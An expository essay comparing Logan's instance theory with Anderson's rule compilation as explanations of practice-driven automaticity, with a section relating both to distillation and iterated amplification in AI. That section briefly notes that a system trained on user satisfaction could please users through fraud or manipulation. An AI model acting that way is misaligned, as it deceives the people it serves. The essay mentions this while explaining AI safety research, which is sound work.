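# Instance Theory and Rule Compilation: Two Accounts of How Practice Makes Performance Automatic, and What They Say About Distilled Models

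## Automaticity, practice and distillation: the background

Automaticity is fast, low-effort performance that comes with practice. A practised typist does not hunt for the keys, and a practised reader does not spell out the words. Psychologists agree that practice has this effect, but they disagree about what the person has learned. In 1988 Gordon Logan proposed instance theory, which holds that the person has stored answers from earlier occasions and now retrieves them. John Anderson, in his ACT and later ACT-R theories, proposed that the person has turned instructions and general rules into fast rules for the particular task. A related question in machine learning is whether a neural network trained to reproduce the outputs of a slower procedure has learned the procedure or only its answers.

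A laboratory task called alphabet arithmetic illustrates the dispute. An adult sees an equation such as A + 2 = C and has to decide whether it is true, where the digit gives the number of letters to count forward. On the first day, the adult starts at A, counts "B, C", compares the result with the letter on the right and answers "true". This slow method, called the initial algorithm, works for any letter and any digit, though J + 7 = Q takes much longer. After weeks of practice, the adult sees A + 2 = C and just answers. Adults suit the task because they know the alphabet by heart but have hardly ever memorized sums of letters, so researchers can observe the whole change from counting to just answering in the laboratory.

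### The marks of automatic performance

Psychologists usually recognize automatic performance by several features. It is fast, and it takes so little effort that a person can do something else at the same time. It starts without intention and is hard to stop. Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, gives the example of a driver who sets out for a restaurant, falls into deep conversation with a guest and arrives at the office instead. Automatic performance is also hard to introspect on. A practised adult cannot report any steps between seeing A + 2 = C and answering.

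An experiment by Shiffrin and Schneider (1977), in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, shows how hard it can be to unlearn a practised response. Four people looked for target letters in a series of frames, each shown for a fifth of a second. The targets always came from one set of nine consonants and the distractors from another. Over 1,500 trials the share of targets they caught rose from just over half to about 90%, and after some 600 trials they reported that they no longer rehearsed the list of targets. After 2,100 trials the experimenters swapped the two sets. Detection fell well below its level at the start of training, and people needed about 2,100 trials to reach 90% again, compared with about 900 the first time. Their attention apparently still went to the old targets, which were now distractors.

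The features used to identify automatic processes do not always occur together. Moors (2016), in *Automaticity*, a review of the evidence, cites work in which people became conscious of stimuli they were not attending to, as long as the stimuli were shown for long enough and were not masked by another image. Brief, masked stimuli remained unconscious even when people attended to them. So a process can run without attention and still be open to introspection, or the reverse. One factor can also make up for another. For example, diverting a reader's attention impairs the processing of repeated words less than that of new ones. Moors concludes that automaticity is a matter of degree, that researchers can at best call one process more automatic than another, and that they should say which feature they mean.

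Logan had a different objection to defining automaticity by a list of opposites (fast against slow, effortless against effortful). Such a list presupposes that all non-automatic performance has something in common, but beginners can use endlessly varied methods, and there is no reason to expect any one property in all of them. He therefore defined automaticity by its mechanism. Performance is automatic when it is based on retrieving a past solution from memory in a single step, however many trials it takes to reach that point. Moors objects that this builds an insufficiently tested explanation into the definition. The objection seems right for comparing Logan with Anderson, because if "automatic" means "retrieved", nobody can ask whether some automatic performance comes from a fast rule.

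### Facts, skills and the curve of practice

Much of the dispute depends on the distinction between declarative and procedural knowledge. Declarative knowledge is knowledge of facts, such as that C follows B or that A + 2 = C. Procedural knowledge is knowledge of how to do something, such as how to step forward through the alphabet while keeping count. People can usually state the facts they know, but they demonstrate a skill mainly by performing it.

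As Moors describes Anderson's position, a person who repeatedly applies the same procedure stores it in procedural memory and can then retrieve and apply it directly. If the stimuli also stay the same, the person stores the links between particular inputs and outputs in declarative memory as well. Someone who sees A + 2 = C every day therefore practises both the procedure and that particular answer, while someone who sees a new letter and digit on each trial practises only the procedure. This is why experimenters care so much about whether items repeat.

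Whatever people are learning, the gains follow a regular course, large at first and then smaller and smaller. The traditional description is the power law of practice:

RT = a + bN^(−c)

RT is the response time and N the number of practice trials. The constant a is the time that practice cannot remove, perhaps the minimum needed to see the stimulus and press a key. b is how much longer than that minimum the first trial takes, and c is the rate of learning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 1 second, b is 4 seconds and c is 0.5. The adult then needs 5 seconds for the first A + 2 = C, 3 seconds for the fourth, 2 for the sixteenth and 1.5 for the sixty-fourth. The three trials after the first cut the time by two seconds, but the 48 trials after the sixteenth cut it by only half a second. A plot of RT − a against N on logarithmic scales is a straight line with slope −c.

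By the 1980s the power law was so well established that Logan thought any theory of skill that could not produce it should be rejected immediately. The evidence has since shifted. The power law's main rival is an exponential curve, RT = a + be^(−cN), on which each trial brings the same proportion of the remaining improvement. On a power curve that proportion is c/N, so it shrinks with practice. In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom found that the power curve fit better in all 15 experiments they examined, but they had averaged over participants. Averaging can make exponential curves look like a power curve. Early in practice all learners improve the average, but later only the slow learners still do, so the average levels off more gradually than any individual's curve.

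Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, modelled individual learners in 17 data sets and found that an exponential form fit best in 15 of them. In 13 of the 17, the best-fitting curve included a delay, an initial stretch of slow improvement. The plain power law was never the best fit. The data ranged from visual search to mental arithmetic and motor learning, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one task. But a single smooth curve may be the wrong model. Lovelett, Vul and Rickard, in *Modeling practice-related reaction time speedup using hierarchical Bayesian methods*, tested an account in which learners first run an algorithm that takes constant time, then shift to retrieving the solution, which gets faster along a power curve. This account predicted held-out data better than the delayed exponential did.

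The curve is of limited help in choosing between Logan and Anderson. Instance theory and ACT-R both tried to explain the power law, and Evans and colleagues include both among the theories that now need to be re-examined. An adult who speeds up from 5 seconds to 1.5 seconds might be recalling the answer or counting by a much better method.

### Two answers

In Logan's account, the practised adult answers from memory. Having met A + 2 = C many times, the adult has stored many traces of answering "true" and retrieves one of them before the counting is done. The counting itself need not have improved, and the adult can still use it. Logan's everyday model is children's arithmetic, in which a child first adds 3 and 4 by counting and with experience comes to know the sum by rote. This learning is item-based, or confined to the particular items practised, so it should help little with a letter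 and digit the adult has never seen together.

Anderson argues that the practised adult has acquired a better way of doing the task. The beginner holds instructions in mind and interprets them at each step, and practice turns them into rules that apply directly in the right situation. Because this process-based learning improves the method, the improvement should carry over to new letters. Anderson does not deny that people also remember answers to items they see repeatedly, and in ACT-R a rule can incorporate a remembered fact. The disagreement is therefore over whether retrieval is the whole of automaticity or one part of it. This is hard to settle because, as Moors notes, success on new stimuli does not by itself prove that a person has a rule. Associations with similar old stimuli can also produce it.

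### Amplification and distillation

Machine learning can also turn slow work into fast answers through distillation, which trains a model to reproduce directly what a slower or larger system produces. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) made distillation one half of a repeating cycle called iterated amplification. They had in mind tasks that no single person can perform or even judge well, such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. Such tasks have no correct answers to train on, and training on a convenient substitute, such as user satisfaction, can lead a system to please its users by fraud or manipulation.

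The cycle involves a person, H, and a model, X. H splits a hard question into subquestions, passes each one to a copy of X and composes an answer from the replies. This amplified procedure is slow because each question takes several model calls. The developers then train X on the questions and final answers until it can give such answers in a single call. The improved X replaces the old one in the amplified procedure, which can then handle somewhat harder questions, and the cycle repeats. At first X answers at random and cannot help H, so it begins by learning the simple answers that H can give alone.

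Suppose, again using letters and digits, that X can already add 2 to any letter and H wants A + 4. H asks X for A + 2 and gets C, then asks for C + 2 and gets E, so H answers E. Training then pairs A + 4 with E directly. In the next round, H can find A + 8 by asking for A + 4 and then E + 4.

One of the five test tasks in the experiments by Christiano and colleagues was close to this. The network received a permutation, a rule that rearranges up to 64 elements, and had to output where an element ends up after k applications of the rule. ("Next letter", with Z leading back to A, is a permutation of 26 elements.) A short program stood in for H and split the k steps into two halves, with one extra step when k was odd. The researchers also trained a separate model to imitate how H split and recombined problems, so that they could consult H less often. H's working was therefore training data for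 that model, but not for the network that learned to answer quickly.

The method learned all five tasks almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The networks cannot have succeeded by storing whole questions with their answers, because 64 elements have so many permutations that a random one in the test was almost never one the networks had already seen. They must have learned something more general, but the accuracy scores do not show whether it was halving and recombining or some other method. Because the tasks were artificial and a program did the splitting, the results are not evidence that people can split up real problems this way.

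*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post summarizing Christiano's proposal, points out that AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself to play Go, follows a similar pattern. A network suggests moves, and a slow search uses these suggestions to explore how the game might continue and choose better moves. The developers then train the network to predict what the search would choose. In Go, winning gives the training an outside standard, which iterated amplification lacks. Its only standard for a good answer is how H splits questions and combines the replies. OpenAI described the hoped-for result as a fully automated system that solves highly composite tasks without having had a direct training signal for them.

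### Why it matters what the fast model learned

Christiano and colleagues wrote that splitting a problem into subquestions serves only to generate training data, and that what X learns "will generally not mirror the structure used in training". They considered this a strength, because solving a problem piece by piece can be much less efficient than solving it as a whole. An adult who no longer counts from A to C has become more efficient in the same way. But the adult has done the counting many times, whereas X is trained only on questions and final answers, some of which are answers to subquestions.

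A model that learned the procedure and a model that learned only its answers can be indistinguishable on questions like those in training. A model that halves and recombines can handle a new combination of letter and digit as long as each step is sound, but one that stored answers, or found a shortcut that happens to fit the training questions, may fail on it. In the intended uses nobody has an answer key, so the failure could go unnoticed. The amplified procedure produces a transcript of subquestions and replies that a person can read, but the fast model gives only an answer.

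The distillation step must produce a fast model "which behaves as H would have behaved", in the words of *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, without losing important aspects of what H values. The post's example is a personal assistant built this way, with one copy of the model arranging meetings, another choosing lunch and another balancing the client's budget. Suppose H always checks the budget before ordering lunch. A distilled model that had learned only what H usually orders would match H until money ran short. A reader commenting on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), a post about the same parallel, thought that making distillation safe was probably the hardest part of the whole approach.

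Errors can also spread through the cycle, because each distilled model becomes a component of the next amplified procedure. In the permutation task, Christiano and colleagues found that the amplified procedure was slightly less accurate at each level than the model was at the level below, because one correct answer required several correct replies from the model. They also warned that the training questions have to cover every subquestion H might ask, as well as the questions people care about. The questions in their experiments already provided this coverage, but for realistic tasks they left it to the system's designer to anticipate what H will ask.

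## Logan's instance theory: stored answers race the algorithm

In instance theory, an adult who has checked A + 2 = C seventy times has seventy separate memories of doing so. Logan calls each memory an instance. It records the person's goal, the stimulus, how the person interpreted it and the response. Practice only adds more instances to retrieve. It doesn't make the adult count faster or change how memory works. Logan attributed beginners' slowness to a lack of knowledge, while most psychologists of the time attributed it to a lack of attention or mental capacity.

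### Three assumptions about memory

The theory assumes that attending to something is enough to store it, whether or not the person means to remember it. Logan points to experiments on incidental learning, in which people work with material without trying to learn it. Their later memory for it is usually closer to that of people who did try than to chance. Storage is unavoidable on this view, but it can be poor. People remember words less well if they attended only to how the words looked, or if they were busy with a second task.

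Logan assumes that practised actions leave memory traces, even though drivers who pull away from a stop light on "automatic pilot" often cannot remember having done it. He attributes this forgetting to difficulty with retrieval. Recalling one particular start means picking it out from thousands like it, as if looking for one tree in a forest, and the search gets harder as the forest grows. Doing the task again only requires finding the forest, which gets easier as it grows.

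Logan also assumes that attention is enough to trigger retrieval. The familiar evidence is the Stroop effect, in which people are slow to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, such as BLUE printed in red. Logan cites an experiment by Kahneman and Henik in which people saw two words, one coloured and one black, and named the colour of the coloured one. BLUE interfered much more when it was the coloured word, which people were attending to, than when it was the black one. The interference can disappear if people treat the word as a string of letters, and Logan takes this to mean that the person's goal is also part of what prompts the memory.

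The remaining assumption is that people store and retrieve every encounter separately. In the rival strength theories, repetition strengthens a single link between a stimulus and a response, so seventy encounters with A + 2 = C leave one strong link. Both kinds of theory predict item-based learning, so better performance on practised items isn't evidence for one over the other.

### The race

When a familiar stimulus appears, the person begins the initial algorithm, and attending to the stimulus starts retrieving the stored instances at the same moment. Each retrieval takes a random amount of time. The algorithm or the fastest instance, whichever finishes first, supplies the answer. Logan offered this race as the simplest model of how people come to rely on the algorithm or on memory, and he allowed that they may eventually decide to trust memory and stop running the algorithm.

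Memory can win even if retrieving any single instance is slower than working out the answer. Suppose that counting takes 2 seconds on average and retrieving one instance takes 4. Suppose also that both times follow an exponential distribution, in which a process that is still running is equally likely to finish at any moment, however long it has already taken. The rates of finishing then add up. Counting finishes at a rate of 1/2 per second and n instances at a rate of n/4 per second, so

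mean response time = 1 / (1/2 + n/4) = 4 / (n + 2) seconds

chance that counting wins = (1/2) / (1/2 + n/4) = 2 / (n + 2)

With no instances, the adult takes 2 seconds on average. One instance lowers the mean to 1.33 seconds, although counting still wins two times in three. With two instances, the mean is 1 second and counting wins half the time. With 18, the mean is 0.2 seconds and counting wins one time in ten. Even a single instance that is slower than counting on average helps, because on some trials it is retrieved before counting finishes.

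Logan also simulated races with more realistic, roughly bell-shaped distributions. The algorithm averaged between 350 and 450 milliseconds, and a single retrieval averaged 400 or 500. Across all conditions, the algorithm won 21% of the races after 16 presentations of an item and 16% after 32. On the first presentation, responses took 97 milliseconds longer with the slowest algorithm than with the fastest. By the 32nd, the difference had shrunk to 15 milliseconds, although no algorithm had improved. This makes it harder to infer people's methods from their response times. If practised adults no longer take longer when there are more letters to count, they may have found a better way of counting, or they may be remembering the answer almost every time.

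### Why each repetition saves less than the last

Each stored instance adds another chance of an unusually fast retrieval. But the faster the best retrieval already is, the harder it is to beat, so each new instance speeds up responses less than the one before. Response times also become less variable as instances accumulate, because a response can be slow only if every retrieval is slow.

The argument becomes exact if retrieval times follow a Weibull distribution, a flexible distribution for quantities that cannot be negative. For a single instance with retrieval time T,

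P(T > t) = exp[−(t/λ)^k]

The scale λ stretches or shrinks the whole distribution and k sets its shape. When k is 1 the distribution is exponential. With somewhat larger values it has a hump and a long right tail, as response times usually do. The fastest of n independent retrievals takes longer than t only if all n of them do, so the probabilities multiply:

P(fastest > t) = exp[−n(t/λ)^k] = exp[−(t / λn^(−1/k))^k]

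This is again a Weibull distribution with the same shape, but its scale has shrunk from λ to λn^(−1/k). The mean and the standard deviation are both proportional to the scale:

mean = λn^(−1/k) × Γ(1 + 1/k)

SD = λn^(−1/k) × √[Γ(1 + 2/k) − Γ(1 + 1/k)²]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The terms that contain it do not depend on n, so the mean and the standard deviation both fall as power functions of practice with the same exponent, 1/k.

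With k = 2 and λ = 1,000 milliseconds, one instance gives a mean retrieval time of about 886 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 463. Four instances halve both, to 443 and 232, and sixteen halve them again, to 222 and 116. The first three additional instances save 443 milliseconds, and the next twelve save half as much. In a real task, response time also includes time that practice cannot remove.

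Other theories at the time also predicted that the mean would follow a power curve, but according to Logan none of them predicted anything about the standard deviation. In *Shapes of Reaction-Time Distributions and Shapes of Learning Curves*, Logan (1992) deduced that the entire distribution of response times must shrink along the same curve, and that its shape parameter, k, must be the reciprocal of the learning exponent. These predictions mostly held in 12 data sets from two experiments.

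The model may also explain why some skills take so long to become automatic. If people store or retrieve only some of their encounters with a stimulus, fewer instances enter the race and the exponent is smaller. Logan suspected that Shiffrin and Schneider's participants needed thousands of trials because the letter displays were hard to remember. He added that researchers usually plot progress against sessions, although the theory depends on how many times a person has seen each stimulus. When a session includes many stimuli, each one appears rarely, so learning looks slower than it is.

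### Repeated words and new ones

Logan's first tests used lexical decision, a task in which people see a string of letters and decide as quickly as possible whether it is a word. In Experiment 1, 24 people judged the same ten four-letter words and ten nonwords in each of 16 blocks. They also completed 16 blocks in which every string was new, which gave them practice at the task without repeating any strings. The curves fitted to the results fall from about 586 to 498 milliseconds for the repeated words, and from about 698 to 527 for the repeated nonwords. Responses to new strings improved only slightly. Errors on repeated nonwords fell from 11% to 4%, so people were not getting faster by being less careful.

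Most of the gain was therefore specific to the strings people had practiced. If practice had only made them better at recognizing words in general, they would have improved as much on new strings as on old ones. The gain on nonwords could have another explanation, however. People might have answered "nonword" by default whenever no word came to mind, and they would have done so sooner as their decisions about words got faster. They could also have prepared differently for blocks of familiar strings.

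Experiment 2 solved both problems by mixing the strings within each block. Its 26 participants saw some strings once and others two, four, six, eight or ten times, in random order. They still became faster at responding to repeated nonwords than to new ones. But strings that appeared more often also reappeared sooner, so people may have benefited only from having seen them recently. In Experiment 3, each string appeared once per block, for between one and 16 blocks in a row. The average gap between appearances was 12 trials for half of the 32 participants and 24 for the others. People still benefited from repetition, and the length of the gap made no detectable difference.

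People rejected repeated nonwords faster, so they had apparently learned what to say about each particular string. If repetition had merely made the strings more familiar, a repeated nonword should have seemed more like a word, and people should have rejected it more slowly.

The experiments give limited evidence that the mean and standard deviation share an exponent. In all three, power curves with a shared exponent fit almost as well as curves with separate exponents. But for the repeated nonwords in Experiment 1, the separate exponents were 0.33 for the mean and 0.97 for the standard deviation, and using them reduced the typical error by only about a millisecond. Since such different exponents fit about as well as a shared one, we can't tell much from the data about whether the true exponents are equal.

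### One trace per encounter

In Experiment 5, Logan tried to distinguish instance theory from strength theory. The experiment used five-letter words, pronounceable nonwords and unpronounceable nonwords. One group of 12 people decided throughout whether each string was a word. Another group of 12 alternated between deciding whether a string was a word on one presentation and whether it was pronounceable on the next. A pronounceable nonword thus called for "no" on one presentation and "yes" on the next. Two further groups did the same with pronounceability as the main task. After 16 blocks, everyone estimated how often each string had appeared, from 0 to 16 times.

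In some strength theories, conflicting interpretations of a stimulus cancel each other out. If so, people who alternated between interpretations should have had little strength left for those strings, and should have both responded more slowly and judged less accurately how often they had seen them. If each encounter leaves its own instance, alternating makes the retrieved answers less useful, but all the instances remain in memory and can be counted to judge frequency.

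People who always made word decisions gained more speed from repetition than people who alternated between decisions, and the difference was largest for pronounceable nonwords. To keep the comparison fair, Logan used only presentations on which both groups made the same decision. The first group had no such advantage in estimating frequency, and the alternating group's estimates were, if anything, slightly more accurate.

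This is good evidence against theories in which opposing experiences cancel out. It does not exclude a mixed theory in which strength determines speed and separate memories support the estimates. Logan answered that separate instances can explain both speed and the estimates, so anyone who adds strength must show that it is needed. The results summarized here are also only from the word-decision groups. In the pronunciation groups, which made up half the participants, alternating had no reliable overall effect on speed, so there was no contrast between speed and memory to explain.

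### The Weibull and the power law

Logan used the statistics of extreme values to explain why retrieval times should follow a Weibull distribution. He argued that the minimum of many positive random quantities tends towards a Weibull, just as the average of many random quantities tends towards a normal distribution. The shortest of a large number of retrieval times should therefore end up following the power law, whatever the distribution of single retrieval times.

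In 1995 the mathematical psychologist Hans Colonius objected to this argument. A theorem about the minimum of very many retrievals does not show that single retrievals have a Weibull distribution, and people gain most of their speed in the first dozen or so encounters, when there are few retrievals. The theorem is also less general than Logan thought. Lognormal times, for instance, are always positive, but their minimum tends towards a different distribution and never settles into a power curve. Logan had acknowledged that there might be departures from the power law with few instances, and his simulations partly answer the objection. They used truncated normal distributions instead of Weibulls, and power curves fit the results to within 6 milliseconds over 32 presentations, a discrepancy that would be hard to detect in laboratory response times.

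The inference does work in reverse. If the average time of the fastest of n retrievals follows an exact power function for every n, then single retrieval times must have a Weibull distribution. But then the evidence for the Weibull is the power law, which is itself in doubt.

Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort argued in 2000 that the power law of practice results from averaging individual learners' exponential curves. Logan's close fits to the power law don't answer this objection, because he fitted averages over about two dozen people. If the law is false of individuals, his requirement that every theory of skill produce it counts against his own model, which predicts the law.

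It counts against the retrieval times in the model, however, more than against the idea that people retrieve instances. Suppose, to take a deliberately crude case, that counting always takes 2 seconds, a successful retrieval always takes half a second, and each stored instance has a 10% chance of coming to mind. After N encounters, the chance that none of them does is 0.9^N, so

mean response time = 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.9^N seconds

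This curve is exactly exponential, and it comes from separate instances racing an unchanging algorithm. But the prediction about variability no longer holds, because the standard deviation would now rise until memory supplied half the answers and then fall.

### Choosing instead of racing

Rickard (1997), in *Bending the Power Law*, agreed that practised people retrieve their answers but rejected the race. In his theory, a person can complete only one retrieval from memory at a time. Calculating is a series of retrievals, such as remembering that 17 − 4 is 13, so a person can't finish a calculation and retrieve the final answer at the same time. At the start of each trial, the first step of the algorithm competes with the direct answer, and whichever wins suppresses the other. Rickard also replaced separate instances with a single representation of each item that grows stronger with repetition.

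Each method then speeds up along its own power curve. The overall average is a mixture of the two, and it bends away from a power curve while people are switching. If P is the proportion of trials on which people calculate,

mean = P × (mean when calculating) + (1 − P) × (mean when retrieving)

The variance also includes P(1 − P) times the squared difference between the two means. If calculating takes 4 seconds and retrieving takes 1.5, an even mixture of the two has a standard deviation of at least 1.25 seconds, even if each method always takes the same time.

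Rickard tested this with an invented operation called pound arithmetic. To solve 4 # 17, a person subtracts 4 from 17, adds 1 and adds the result to 17, which gives 31. Eighteen people practised 12 problems for 90 blocks over five sessions. For a third of the problems, they then reported whether they had calculated or remembered the answer. By about the 60th block they nearly always reported remembering, and for 41% of the items they switched cleanly from always calculating to always remembering.

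The overall response times departed systematically from a power curve, but when Rickard separated the trials by reported method, each set followed its own power curve. One further participant kept calculating to the end, and his times followed a smooth power curve. Logan's theory predicts that the mean and standard deviation of response times fall with the same exponent, but in 16 of the 18 people who switched methods, the mean fell with a steeper exponent.

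Both theories accounted for 94% of the variance, but Rickard's needed nine adjustable parameters to Logan's five. In a second experiment, on alphabet arithmetic, Rickard's model fit slightly better with ten parameters to Logan's fifteen. That experiment also produced what may be the strongest evidence against the race. If memory races the algorithm, it should start winning sooner when the algorithm is slow, so people should switch to memory earlier on problems that take more counting. But the 21 participants reported remembering at nearly the same rate whether the digit was 3 (79% of trials), 5 (79%) or 7 (80%).

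Other data show the same bends. *The strategy specific nature of improvement* (1998), by Delaney, Reder and colleagues, also concluded from four experiments in mental arithmetic that the power law describes improvement within a strategy better than improvement overall. *A CMPL alternative account of practice effects in numerosity judgment tasks* (1999) reanalyzed an experiment in which people judged the number of dots in a pattern. It found that for large numbers of dots the variance first rose and then fell, which existing versions of instance theory did not predict. But the crude race with all-or-none retrieval also produces a rise and fall, so the pattern is better evidence against Logan's assumptions about retrieval times than against the idea of a race.

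Logan had also seen a bend, in the hardest problems of his alphabet arithmetic experiment. He attributed it to a change in how people remembered those problems, because several said they had begun to learn them deliberately, with mnemonics. Rickard replied that nobody had fitted such a model to the data or independently checked that people change how they remember when the bend appears.

A 1991 study by Compton and Logan gave more direct evidence for the race. They asked people doing alphabet arithmetic how they had found each answer, and on 24% of the problems people said they had counted and remembered at the same time. These reports came mostly in the middle of practice, as expected if the two processes race. In a follow-up with more response options, simultaneous reports fell to 9%, and about half the participants made none. Rickard suspected that people had chosen "both" when they could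 not tell what they had done. That may be right, but his own analysis also relies on people's reports to sort trials. Response times from experiments by Carrier and Pashler offer his side some support. People in those experiments could not retrieve a memory while choosing a response to a tone, though the memories had not had the long practice that Logan's theory is about.

### What Logan conceded

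To make the theory easy to analyse, Logan assumed that the algorithm never improves, though he wrote that this was unlikely to be true in general. Even in Experiment 1, people became a little faster on strings they had never seen. He thought that people can probably learn in more than one way, and compared choosing a theory to choosing a statistical test, where one first checks that the assumptions suit the case. He wrote that Anderson's theory would apply better where people learn general procedures.

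He also suggested that some learning that appears to be process-based might actually depend on memory. Someone who solves a new problem more quickly may have been reminded of an approach that worked on a similar one. Someone who decides that a trout is a fish may store another instance of "fish" instead of the first instance of "trout", and benefit from earlier decisions about salmon. Both explanations are plausible, but they make the theory harder to test. If researchers can decide afterwards what counts as a repetition, they can attribute almost any improvement on new items to old ones. The 1988 model is stricter because an instance of one stimulus doesn't help with another.

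Researchers have since extended the idea to reading and typewriting, and *Motor control for instance* extends it to basic movements such as reaching and standing. In 1988, Logan more modestly proposed treating the theory as a null hypothesis, meaning that researchers should ask how much of the improvement stored answers can explain before crediting people with a better method.

A race between memory and calculation cannot explain all of the speedup in pound arithmetic. People took about 13 seconds per problem at first, but when Rickard tested them on new problems after the last practice session, they took about 8 seconds. Stored answers to the 12 practised problems could not have supplied the answers to new ones. Rickard thought that people had probably consulted their instruction sheets at the start and no longer needed to. On the practised problems, the last calculations took only about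 3.6 seconds. A race could explain some of that further gain even if calculation did not improve, because once memory is fast, only the quickest calculations finish before it. But it cannot explain why one participant, who never switched to memory, kept calculating faster until the end.

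## Rule compilation in ACT and ACT-R

Rickard's participant who never switched to memory must have become better at calculating. John Anderson's theories of skill try to explain this kind of improvement. They treat a skill as a set of production rules, which are IF-THEN units such as "IF the light is red, THEN stop". A rule acts, or fires, when its condition matches the current situation. With practice, people acquire new rules that do in one step what previously took several. Anderson and his colleagues wrote the theories as computer programs, so a model built in ACT-R has to perform a task from beginning to end and predict how long each step takes. Researchers still work this way, and *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026) calls production rules a dominant form of representation in accounts of skill.

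### From instructions to rules

In the 1960s, Paul Fitts divided skill learning into stages, from slow and error-prone to fast and accurate. Anderson proposed in 1982 that beginners know a task mainly as facts and experts know it mainly as rules.

Suppose that an adult who is new to alphabet arithmetic has memorized two instructions: start at the letter on the left, then take the digit as the number of letters to count. Facts do nothing by themselves, so the adult needs a general rule to interpret them:

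- IF the goal is to do a task and memory has supplied the next instruction, THEN carry it out.

This rule works for any task that comes with instructions. It is slow, because the adult has to retrieve each instruction before acting on it, and it fails if the adult forgets an instruction or recalls the wrong one.

Anderson's mechanism for getting past this stage, knowledge compilation, has two parts. Proceduralization writes the instruction into the rule, so the adult no longer has to retrieve it:

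- IF the goal is to check a letter sum, THEN start at the letter on the left.
- IF the goal is to check a letter sum and you have found the starting letter, THEN take the digit as the number of letters to count.

Composition then merges rules that fire one after the other:

- IF the goal is to check a letter sum, THEN start at the letter on the left and take the digit as the number of letters to count.

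After that, each successful use strengthens the rule. A stronger rule applies faster and is more likely to be chosen when several rules match, so people can keep improving even when there are no rules left to merge.

The merged rule does not contain A, 2 or C, so it works just as well for J + 7. This is why Anderson expected improvement to carry over to new items. But how widely a compiled rule applies depends on which facts are built into it. The adult also uses facts about particular letters, such as that B follows A. If proceduralization builds that fact into a rule, the rule helps only with sums that require the step from A to B.

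### Learning to program in LISP

Anderson developed the theory most fully for students learning the programming language LISP. *Skill Acquisition* (Anderson, 1985; revised version published 1987) describes a student, BR, who had spent about five hours on the language. Her exercise was to define a function named FIRST that returns the first element of a list. LISP already has a function that does this, CAR, so she only had to learn how to write a definition. She had a general template and a worked example, a function that converts Fahrenheit to Celsius.

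BR copied the example piece by piece. The example had parentheses around one expression because it was itself a calculation. BR put parentheses around her variable in the same place, where they were not needed, and her program failed. More than half of the 38 students who did the exercise with a computer tutor made the same mistake. In informal trials, people who knew no LISP and had only the template, the example and a description of CAR also made it. Anderson concluded that beginners were working largely by analogy, without much understanding of the language.

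He and his colleagues had built a simulation that reproduced BR's major steps. It used general rules for analogy to find a similar problem with a known solution and map that solution onto the current one, as people do when they fill in a tax form by looking at last year's. After the simulation had solved the problem, knowledge compilation produced two new rules. One wrote the opening of a definition for any function of one variable, and the other put the variable's name where the function needed its argument. The new rules didn't require an example to copy from and weren't limited to FIRST.

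These rules should help with the next exercise, a function called SECOND that returns the second element of a list. Students using the tutor made a median of two errors in the outline of the definition on FIRST and none on SECOND, and their median time to type the outline fell from 237 seconds to 96. Errors in specifying the variable fell from three to none, and the time from 96 seconds to 26.

SECOND was a new and somewhat harder problem, so students could not have solved it by recalling their answer to FIRST. But they could have copied the outline of that answer, which gave them a correct and very similar example. They had also had more practice with the tutor. The improvement shows that solving one problem can help a great deal with another of the same form, but not that the students had acquired Anderson's rules.

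A more distinctive prediction is that practice at working out what a piece of code does should help little with writing code, because a rule runs only from IF to THEN. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *The Role of Examples and Rules*, cite a study in which LISP students were much better in the direction they had practised, although a replication also found some benefit in the other direction. Their own experiments looked for the same asymmetry in practised rules about dates.

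### Why Anderson dropped knowledge compilation

By 1998 Anderson had abandoned knowledge compilation. Taatgen and Lee (2003), in *Production Compilation*, attribute this to a lack of evidence and to what Anderson called "computational misbehavior". Programs that used the mechanism had too many opportunities to learn faulty rules, some of which sent the program into an endless loop or made it stop before it had finished.

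This could happen with counting, for example. A correct rule for A + 2 moves to the next letter only while there are letters left to count. If merging or generalizing removes that condition, the rule still matches after C and fires again for D, E and so on. A rule that wrongly signals the end of the count after one letter would stop at B. ACT*, the 1983 version of the theory, could also produce faulty rules through mechanisms that dropped conditions or replaced particular values with variables.

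Knowledge compilation could also make a program more capable than the people it was meant to model. The same was true of chunking, the learning mechanism in Soar, a rival architecture that Allen Newell and his colleagues developed. When Soar has no applicable rule, or cannot choose between several, it sets a subgoal. Once it has achieved the subgoal, it creates a rule that summarizes all the work involved, for use the next time. Taatgen and Lee point out that either mechanism could produce a single rule for adding any three numbers in one step. People generally cannot do this even after long experience. Both mechanisms also tended to build larger and larger rules, which took too much computation to match against the situation.

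### Merging two rules at a time

Niels Taatgen developed the replacement, production compilation, during a sabbatical in 1999. *Skill Acquisition*, his short account of his research, says that ACT-R at the time had no plausible way of learning new rules for a particular task. Production compilation combines proceduralization and composition in one operation and strictly limits the result.

The limit arises because an ACT-R rule can request at most one fact from declarative memory, and memory can retrieve only one fact at a time. Using a fact therefore takes two rules, one to request it and another to act on it once it is retrieved. Production compilation merges these into a new rule that contains the fact and no longer needs to retrieve it. Because the new rule can also make only one request, compilation cannot combine a series of retrievals into a single general rule.

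Taatgen and Lee illustrate this with the addition of three numbers. In slightly simplified form, a person begins with these rules:

- Rule 1: IF the task is to add three numbers, THEN look up the sum of the first two.
- Rule 2: IF the task is to add three numbers and memory has supplied the sum of the first two, THEN look up that sum plus the third number.
- Rule 3: IF the task is to add three numbers and memory has supplied the total, THEN give the total as the answer.

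Suppose the numbers are 1, 2 and 3. Rule 1 requests 1 + 2, memory returns 3, and Rule 2 uses it to request 3 + 3. Merging these two rules removes the retrieval of 1 + 2 = 3:

- Rule 1&2: IF the task is to add 1, 2 and some third number, THEN look up 3 plus the third number.

The new rule has to mention 1 and 2, because only for those numbers is it safe to assume that the first sum is 3. It still works for any third number. The next time the person adds 1, 2 and 3, Rule 1&2 fires, memory returns 6 and Rule 3 gives the answer. Merging those two rules removes the retrieval of 3 + 3 = 6:

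- Rule 1&2&3: IF the task is to add 1, 2 and 3, THEN answer 6.

Rules 2 and 3 can instead merge first, into a rule that answers 6 when the first sum is 3 and the third number is also 3. Merging Rule 1 with that rule gives the same final result.

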